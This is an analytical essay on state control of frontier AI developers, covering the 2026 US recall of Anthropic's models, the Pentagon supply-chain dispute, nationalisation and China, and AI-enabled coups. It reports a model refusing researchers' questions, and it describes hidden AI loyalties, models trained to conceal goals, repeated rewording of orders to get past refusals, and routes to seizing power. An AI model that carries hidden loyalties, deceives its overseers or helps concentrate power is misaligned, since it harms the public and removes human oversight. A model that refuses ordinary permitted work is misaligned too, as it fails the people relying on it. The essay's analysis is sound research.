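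On 26 June Commerce exempted selected partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter seen by Reuters and summarised in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep these commitments.

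Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. It trained a new filter that, in over 99 percent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found, though the filter also refuses more programming requests that are harmless. Some of these promises continued work already under way, and Anthropic might have made them anyway. But it made them after more than two weeks of earning nothing abroad and almost nothing at home from its best models, and the government's veto over two existing models had also given it a say in future ones.

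The US government has also influenced model releases without formally ordering developers to comply. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to chosen partners. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he did not think the process was optimal.

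The best defence of the directive is that a government that learns of a real danger may have to act within hours and may be unable to publish what it knows. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent procedure and technical standards. Without published standards, a developer cannot tell in advance which flaw will lead to a recall, so its safest course is to stay on good terms with officials.

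### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the same government. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had used Claude on classified systems. Claude was reportedly used in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to Al Jazeera's reporting in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic had loosened its terms for customers like the department but still excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

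In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later an official ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

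Both sides could claim to be defending the law. The department's clause leaves government lawyers to decide what is lawful, often in secret and in a field where Congress has written few rules, while Anthropic's terms let a private company rule out things that an elected government may legally do.

The cost of refusing depends on how far such a designation reaches. A hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year, including $0.2 billion from the armed forces and $3 billion from companies that hold military contracts. Of that $3 billion, $0.5 billion is for work on those contracts. If the armed forces stop buying, the developer loses 2 percent of its revenue. The loss rises to 7 percent if contractors must also stop using its models in military work, and to 32 percent if they must stop dealing with it altogether. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business,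 a figure no court has assessed.

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first, section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements.

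*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under the judge's ruling, the Pentagon, like any customer, may reject a supplier's terms and choose other AI. But it may not go beyond the disputed contract by telling all federal agencies to cut ties with the company and forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it. In the invented example, the ruling allows the 2 percent loss from the Pentagon's own decision to stop buying but forbids the 32 percent loss from the wider measures.

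The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might sabotage or manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work on its contracts.

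The majority held that the law does not require bad intent and that Hegseth's conclusion only had to be reasonable, so it made no finding that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read this law, too, as requiring a malicious motive.

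Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning could apply to almost any closed model, since every developer trains its models to refuse something. The judges also excused the department for skipping steps that the law requires before an exclusion, and they saw the designation as a response to a rejected contract term rather than retaliation.

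Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

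The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), but it took a long time to do so. It still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is hard to explain if the model was such a danger to operations, unless the department had come to depend on it.

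### The military case against depending on closed vendors

Emil Michael, the head of research and engineering at the department, argued the department's case on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the company's terms exclude weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". His list of exclusions is longer than the two uses in the court's opinion, so either he was being imprecise or the parties disagree about what the terms mean.

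His argument does not depend on Anthropic's particular terms. An army that buys a truck can drive it wherever it likes, but a closed model comes with conditions on its use, its developer may change it with an update, and its training may make it refuse a task nobody thought to test. An officer who plans an operation around the model is relying on the company's future decisions as well as its past ones. Commanders have good reason to dislike that, even when they do not want to do anything Anthropic forbids.

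The department could reduce the danger without forcing any developer to accept its terms. If it bought from three developers, a refusal by one would matter less. If it ran a model on its own computers under a contract that guaranteed supply, nobody could switch the model off, but trained refusals would remain unless the department could retrain it. Open weights allow retraining, but the best open models are Chinese and months behind the best closed ones. The department could also fund its own model, which would remove every outside veto but cost an enormous amount.

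Obedience is only one part of reliability. A model that never refuses but sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank endangers the army that uses it, so a developer that knows its model's error rate may forbid its use in fully autonomous weapons for technical reasons. A supplier's refusal can also restrain a government that wants to misuse force, a benefit the department leaves out of its calculation.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

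The administration has been gentler with the industry as a whole. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a deal to "self-police" and reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to the Indian business news outlet NDTV Profit, though Trump called it "morally binding".

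Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The choice puts someone with access to classified intelligence in charge of relations with companies that keep their best models secret. This could help him notice a dangerous model early, but it could also make it harder for the public to learn what he asked the companies to do.

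The accord formally fits none of the four forms, since a signatory can break it without penalty. But all six companies need things from the same government, such as export licences, merger approvals or federal contracts, and they had watched Anthropic lose its two best models for 19 days over a letter that gave few reasons. A voluntary promise to that government therefore probably binds a company more than its legal force suggests, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is following the accord or an informal instruction. An auditor who published findings would help both the public and any company that wanted to prove it had refused an improper request.

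### Public stakes and nationalisation

Several politicians and officials want the government to own shares in AI companies. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wants it to own 50 percent of the large ones, and officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing power. Kalash argues that nationalisation usually begins with such stakes, subsidies and vetoes, well before any seizure, and that by this definition it has already begun.

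Advocates of public ownership have three aims, and a stake that achieves one may do little for the others. The simplest aim is to share the gains. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly the value implied by Anthropic's offer price in November 2026, would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each of 340 million Americans. A 50 percent stake would be worth about $2,200 each. A government could instead raise the tax on profits, which would apply to every AI company without making the government a part-owner. But many AI developers have little profit to tax, while a share can gain value even when the company is losing money.

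A passive stake in an AI company does not improve security, which is one reason for a state to seek control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could protect the weights of a superintelligent system from foreign spies, and predicted that the US government would end up running the work, much as it ran the atomic bomb project. On the day Commerce lifted its controls on Fable, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, a comparison that, taken literally, makes private ownership of them seem strange.

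Advocates of state control also argue that it is more accountable, because voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of an AI company, and that nobody elected the founders who considered in 2015 which five people should decide what was good for the world. But voters can hold a government accountable only if they know what it is doing with the models, and any government would keep secret its most sensitive uses, such as espionage and weapons planning.

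In an essay for R Street, Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright state ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. In his view, markets show which ideas work because many firms make repeated attempts. He thinks officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms, technical approaches and applications to support. He also fears for free speech, because the government would own part of the systems people use to look for information. He argues that broad taxes and general rules can address the same concerns with less risk.

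Training costs already limit frontier AI to a few firms, which weakens Thierer's argument about competition. But a government stake could make it harder for newcomers to join them. In a 1994 article on the history of the Bell telephone company, Thierer argued that a year of federal control from 1918 had helped Bell build its monopoly. A government that owned half of OpenAI would be similarly tempted to protect it from a new competitor like DeepSeek.

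Kalash supports small public stakes but shares this worry, because the same government would be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority. If it owned half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and recalling a dangerous model lowered the share price by 5 percent, the government would lose $37.5 billion, so officials might well hesitate to order the recall. He would therefore put the shares in a separate fund with few or no votes, forbid it to influence what models may say, and give the company no protection from lawsuits, competition law or bankruptcy.

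These limits would remove most of the danger, but also most of the state's control. A passive fund could not have stopped the release of Fable or made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. Anyone who supports public ownership for security or accountability needs the state to have voting rights and board seats, and then has to answer all of Thierer's objections.

### China: party, army and open weights

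Chinese law gives the state several ways to influence private developers and leaves them fewer ways to resist. The Company Law, as revised in 2023, requires companies to provide the conditions for a Communist Party organisation to work inside them. The party's constitution calls for such an organisation wherever there are three or more full party members. In private firms, its tasks include carrying out party policy and overseeing the firm's compliance with the law. The organisation gives the party people inside a developer but no formal vote on what the developer trains.

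Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law places a standing duty on all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. A Chinese developer could in theory dispute the legality of a request, but it is hard to imagine one suing China's defence ministry and winning, as Anthropic did against the US defence department in San Francisco.

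China can also block a model's public release. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a developer whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Its models' output must uphold "core socialist values". The measures do not cover models that developers use only internally, so they control what the Chinese public reads much more closely than what a laboratory can do.

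A state can gain influence over a company by owning a small stake in it. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops AI models, and received one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. A passive fund might hold five times as many shares and have far less influence, because influence depends on the rights that come with the shares.

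China's army also buys AI from private companies. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for technology to flow in both directions between civilian and military users. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 military purchasing records from 2020, and most of the suppliers were private companies. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models.

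DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the Chinese army could use its models even if DeepSeek objected, and a licence condition would probably not prevent this. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on Meta's open-weight Llama, whose terms forbade military use. Neither company could turn away a customer as Anthropic had done.

The same 2017 plan listed openness and open source among its basic principles, so today's open-weight releases are consistent with long-standing policy. They also weaken the state's control in one respect, because the Chinese government cannot recall a model that a company in Brazil has already downloaded, and the company can try to retrain it to discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid. But the government could tell its developers to keep the next model closed, and foreigners who had built on the old one would gradually fall behind.

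Laws and procurement records show what Chinese officials can demand, but they provide much less evidence of how often officials do so. Chinese developers undercut one another's prices and compete for the same customers, which branches of a single state enterprise rarely do. In a crisis, though, the government would probably need less time to make them comply than Washington has needed with Anthropic.

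### Countries without a frontier developer

The governments of the United States and China decide who in other countries may use the best AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They describe access to a frontier model as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from an ally.

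In June, companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the Claude models Fable and Mythos without notice or any remedy in their contracts. Fable had been publicly available for only three days, so few people can have come to rely on it. Losing Mythos was more serious because its users were looking for flaws in important software. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss". American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the remaining domestic and international partners.

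The dependence could become much more harmful as AI gets better at attacking computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. A country that defends itself with older AI than its attackers use could struggle to stop them. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that this danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software.

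European politicians reacted sharply all the same, and some members of the European Parliament spoke of an American "kill switch". Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, asked whether Britain was ready for a world in which others cut it off from the latest technology. Mark Scott, quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate*, writes that the EU and Canada are willing to spend billions on data centres, chips and domestic alternatives to Claude and Gemini. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June, has a similar purpose.

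Matching the frontier would be very expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost grows 2 to 3.5 times a year, or 8 to 43 times over three years. If ten countries that can each afford one frontier model today pooled their money, they could keep up without raising their budgets for a little over three years at the lower rate and less than two at the higher one.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a combination of cheaper measures. A country can keep open-weight models in reserve, negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers it controls, share facilities with its neighbours, train specialists and fix ordinary security failings. A hospital or ministry that runs an open model domestically may still fall behind the newest models. A guarantee of access covers those models, but a producer that fears for its security may break it.

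A country that makes technology others depend on can threaten to retaliate if it loses access to AI. When Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether British dependence on American companies was a security risk, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, spoke of building "technologies that no one else can do without". The Netherlands already has one, since the only maker of machines that print the most advanced chips is Dutch. But withholding the machines would also hurt the Dutch company, and it would take months or years to slow American chip production, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable in an evening.

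Export controls on software have failed before. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of strong encryption, but the policy collapsed once anyone could get equivalent programs free, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). Closed frontier models are easier to control because users never receive a copy. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones, losing access to a closed model will remain a nuisance for most users and a danger for a few. If the gap widens, or China stops publishing model weights, countries that can neither build a frontier model nor download one will have to accept whatever conditions the US and China set.

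## Why rulers with AI workforces would need fewer people

A government or company that controls the best AI still needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry out its plans, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, as Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*. Anyone who runs something that large has to convince many people that it is a good idea, or at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could run it without having to convince them.

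### How coups depend on obedience

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He argues that most officers want to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters can therefore win the army's support by convincing it that nearly everyone has already joined them. One way is to seize the main radio station, according to Good Authority's review of the book, *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Singh rejects the views that coups are won by the stronger side, as in a battle, or by the more popular one, as in an election.

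In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the word that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters, as Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

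Orbach, a historian, thinks Singh pays too little attention to beliefs and civilians. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and the rebels' senior supporters could no longer back it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one coup Singh cites in support of his theory failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

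Singh and these critics disagree about why soldiers obey, but they all describe plotters who need soldiers to obey. An automated army could remove that need.

### What loyalty costs a ruler

A ruler already in office depends on people too. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes the *selectorate*, everyone with a say in choosing the leader, from the *winning coalition*, the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a democracy, the winning coalition is large, so the most efficient way to keep its support is with policies that benefit everyone. A dictator may need only some generals and officials, whom he can reward individually.

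Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model how much a ruler must spend to keep this loyalty. In their model, the ruler falls if any member of the coalition defects to a challenger. The challenger can offer supporters all of the government's revenue today, but he cannot credibly promise them a lasting place in his coalition, because once in power he may prefer other people. A defector has only a W/S chance of such a place, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate.

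If the government spends nothing on the general public, their conditions imply that the ruler has to pay supporters this share of its revenue:

((1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S))²

Here δ is how much a reward in the next period counts compared with the same reward now. The square comes from the assumption that satisfaction grows with the square root of a reward. Suppose revenue is $10 billion a year, the selectorate has 100,000 members and δ is 0.5.

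| Supporters the ruler needs | Reward for each | Total cost | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $89,000 | $4.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 10,000 | $277,000 | $2.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

If AI systems took over the work of most officers and officials, so that the ruler needed 1,000 supporters instead of 50,000, each supporter would cost much more, because a challenger would have fewer people to win over and could offer each of them more. But the total bill would fall by more than two fifths, with most of the saving coming from the cut from 50,000 to 10,000. Even a ruler with very few supporters has to spend a quarter of the revenue as long as someone else can bid for their loyalty. AI systems that obeyed only the ruler would end the bidding, though that last step goes beyond the model, which describes human supporters.

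Rulers also depend on the people whose work they tax. In the same model, public goods such as a free press make citizens more productive but also help them organise a revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments under revolutionary pressure cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian if their revenue required little work from citizens, as with oil money or foreign aid. Governments without such revenue responded with more public goods and more democracy.

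If taxes on AI companies funded most of a state's budget, its leaders would have an income much like oil money. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a country's existing institutions probably have a large effect on whether such income leads to dictatorship.

### Twenty units and one model

Suppose an unlawful order, such as closing the parliament, needs 20 military units, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If one AI model runs all 20 and has the same chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 90 percent, because a single decision applies to all the units.

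Singh's work suggests that real units do not decide independently. Suppose that half of the time officers expect the coup to succeed, and each unit then refuses with a probability of 0.01. The other half of the time they expect it to fail, and each unit refuses with a probability of 0.19. The average probability of refusal is still 0.1, but all 20 units now obey 42 percent of the time.

The plot may also succeed if some units refuse. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because they persuaded other forces not to intervene. The table shows how often the order succeeds if it needs all 20 units and if it needs only 15.

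| Who runs the units | All 20 obey | At least 15 obey |
|---|---|---|
| People who decide independently | 12% | 99% |
| People who watch one another | 42% | 92% |
| One model that refuses 10% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| One model that refuses 99% of the time | 1% | 1% |

If a plotter needs only 15 of 20 units to obey and refusals are rare, he does slightly better with people than with a single model that refuses equally often. The model helps him most with orders that many people would refuse. If each unit independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, at least 15 of the 20 obey only 2 percent of the time, while a single model running all of them obeys half the time.

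If one model ran every unit in an army and reliably refused unlawful orders, no unit would carry them out, which is more protection than any human army offers. But the model has to withstand repeated attempts. If a plotter tries 100 wordings of an order, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A colonel given the same order repeatedly would probably report it long before the hundredth attempt. Whoever trains the model, or can replace it, also decides how the whole army will respond.

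### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors that could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country.

*Loyalty to one leader* means that an institution's AI systems openly put one person's orders first. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because tensions with a rival power are rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides what the robots should do when the two conflict.

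Rules for such conflicts are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and an AI may not have enough information to judge who is right. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left legal responsibility with its human operators. Commanders may not want weapons that can overrule them, as the Department of War's complaints about Claude suggest.

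An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if it appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. An executive whose company had replaced its researchers with AI could order the AI to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model could then pass the loyalty on to models it helped develop, perhaps including some that an army later bought.

Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought still considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. More capable AI could make hidden loyalties harder to detect, especially if outside auditors have weaker tools than the company they are checking. But detection methods will improve too, and nobody knows whether they will improve faster than methods of concealment.

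*Exclusive access* can arise inside a company as well as between companies. Today, many of a developer's employees can use its newest model. If AI replaced the researchers and security rules kept everyone else out, only a few executives or officials might still have access to the strongest system. They could use it to hack the army's automated weapons and take control of them. They could also have it design new weapons and build them in secret, which might work even if the army had not automated anything.

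A person with exclusive access can also more easily obtain the other two advantages. A head of state could ask the system how to get obedient AI into the army, and an executive could use it to hide an AI's loyalty so well that auditors could not find it. The three risks are therefore linked, and their probabilities can't simply be added up.

### How much of the necessary AI exists

The argument depends on AI far more capable than anything available now. Forethought describes systems that outperform the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Some routes to a coup would also require robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

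It also assumes very large numbers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system equivalent to a human worker. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This holds only if the AI needs no more computing power than Forethought attributes to a human brain. If it needed a thousand times as much, the same chips would do the work of 5 to 50 million people. That is still larger than any army, but an existing government could hope to match it.

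Current AI systems are much more capable in some of these areas than in others. They are probably most advanced in computer attack, since the strongest closed models completed the simulated attack on a company network in more than half of their attempts. In research, OpenAI's agents still often needed human help. The models in Payne's war games were so erratic that a sensible plotter would hesitate to rely on them for strategic advice.

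Automation is furthest behind in physical work, and no army has replaced its infantry with machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it concedes that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

AI could replace many of a ruler's officials long before it could replace his soldiers, because most officials work at a desk. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI could read everyone's messages and tax returns and pick out the government's opponents for prosecution under existing laws. Officials who might have refused to take part, or told a journalist, would no longer be there. The police would still have to make the arrests, but a government that uses the law selectively may need to arrest very few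 people.

### Company heads, heads of state and commanders

Forethought considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Each group lacks something the others have.

| | Legal authority | Existing force | Oversight | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Over the company only | None | Board, investors, regulators | High for models used only inside the company |
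| Head of state | Over the government and usually the armed forces | Army and police, whose members can refuse | Legislature, courts, voters, press | Can classify information, but many officials know |
| Military commander | Over certain units, under civilian control | Troops, who can refuse | Superiors, legislature, military courts | Can classify plans, but troop movements are visible |

The head of an AI company has the best opportunity to make AI systems secretly loyal to himself, but the least ability to use force. He needs a government to adopt his systems, or a lead large enough to hack or build an army before the state can stop him. His position therefore depends heavily on how fast AI speeds up AI research. In April 2025, Forethought noted that companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do.

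A head of state can demand obedient AI openly, because he often commands the armed forces already and can point to an emergency. He needs a model good enough to replace reluctant officials, not the best one available, and he may be able to order a company to supply it. This seems the most plausible of the three routes in an established democracy, because it requires the smallest change from how things work now.

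Commanders have led most traditional coups. Singh found that coups by senior generals succeed more often than those by junior officers, because generals can more easily persuade others that the outcome is settled. But a general usually has no say in how developers train the models he uses. He could use those models to seize power only if they obeyed his orders even when they were illegal, or if he had hacking software that could take control of the models.

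Measures that make it harder for one person to seize power can make it easier for another. Hadshar points out that closer government oversight of AI companies would hinder an executive but might help government officials.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei ranked the actors he fears in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), based on their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with competitive AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. China belongs at the top by those criteria because its government already has strong AI developers, a huge security apparatus and few legal limits.

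Amodei's ranking does not contradict Forethought's concern about company executives, because his list covers anyone who might use AI to gain or keep unchecked power, including a ruling party, which can do so without overthrowing anybody. He has an obvious interest in placing AI companies last, though he could have left them out.

### Concentration without a coup

A few people could also come to make all the important decisions while every institution stays formally in place. Hadshar describes two processes that could lead to this, one of them economic. If AI does most of the work, income shifts from workers to the owners of AI, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what everyone else wants. She calls the other process epistemic interference, meaning that people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest.

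People may come to rely on AI advisers to follow events that move too fast for them. Those advisers could favour the companies that built them, because someone trained them to or because nobody checked for bias. A company could also run a separate lobbying campaign for each member of a legislature, offering money and AI help for the next election. Hadshar says this is the least studied part of her argument and acknowledges that people may already be fairly good at resisting persuasion.

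In her fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council and gives Apex three of the seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block a merger that would give the combined company 60 percent of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict that doing so would cause a collapse, and the plan to block it is abandoned. By 2035 the executives of the two companies shape every major decision, although nobody has staged a coup.

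Apex has only three of the nine seats, so its influence depends on the other six members trusting advice they cannot check. In the story, they have only weaker models or models from the same two companies. A council with access to an equally good independent model would be much harder to mislead. The story is plausible only if one developer gets well ahead, which has not happened so far.

Such an arrangement could last much longer than past dictatorships. People whose labour nobody needs gain little by striking, and AI systems could go on pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler's death. Hadshar grants that AI could make nearly everyone rich, and that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture or censor dissidents. People might therefore live comfortably, but only for as long as their rulers wanted them to.

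### Whether existing restraints would hold

Courts and elections restrain leaders today. In 2026, an American judge struck down one of the government's two designations of Anthropic. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and Forethought attributes their rarity to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Courts also depend on this kind of loyalty, because they have no troops and need officials to carry out their rulings.

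The restraint is therefore strong while people hold these posts. It would weaken if AI systems took them over and put the leader's orders first, but it would survive if the systems followed the courts. Elections have a further weakness because they come at fixed intervals. If research went ten times as fast, a four-year term would contain forty years of progress at the present pace, and voters might not get to respond until it was too late.

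Opponents of a would-be ruler would also have AI. Forethought agrees that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. At present, the leading developers have similar capabilities. A legislature could use a good model to spot a dangerous clause in an emergency law or a flaw in a government's legal argument.

But equal access to AI does not give people equal power, because an opposition party with the same model as the president still has no army. Who runs the army's models matters more than who has access to AI. If five independent models each ran four of the 20 units in the example, the probability that all five would obey would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single model. If the five developers used similar training methods, their models might obey in the same situations, and dividing the units among them would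 help less.

Some people think AI that pursues its own goals is the greater danger, and that worrying about human rulers distracts from it. Concentration might even reduce that danger, because a single developer could spend more time on safety. But the race to become that developer could be more reckless.

The two dangers can also occur together. A plotter might use AI that only appears loyal, seize power, and then lose it to the AI. Would-be rulers who feared this might leave AI out of their plans. But people who attempt coups already accept a serious risk of death, so the fear may not stop many of them.

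The hardest objection is that if democracies refuse to automate their armed forces because of the risk of a coup, autocracies that do automate could defeat them. Autocrats have an additional motive to automate, because coups are one of the main ways dictators lose power, as Good Authority notes. A dictator would greatly value an army that could not turn against him, even if it fought no better than his present one.

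However, a dictator would have to trust whoever built the army's AI. He might fear a hidden loyalty to an engineer or a rival in his own party more than he fears his generals, whom he can at least watch. A democracy could also automate its military without putting it all under one person's command, by requiring several people to approve certain orders. This would make the system somewhat slower, which would matter little in planning a campaign but could be dangerous in a missile attack, when a response may be needed within minutes.

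### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

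Experts who rated power centralization, one of the 24 risks, gave it on average an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures (95 percent confidence interval, 12.1 to 24.8 percent). With practical and cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 11 percent. The estimates for AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, were similar, at about 17 and 9 percent.

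Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization was on 23.5 percent of these lists, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been on 12.5 percent of the lists.

None of these figures is the probability of a coup, because the category includes any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that distributes the benefits unfairly. A catastrophe could be a global collapse of democracy or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. A monopolist that overcharged its customers by $25 billion a year would pass that threshold within five years without threatening any government.

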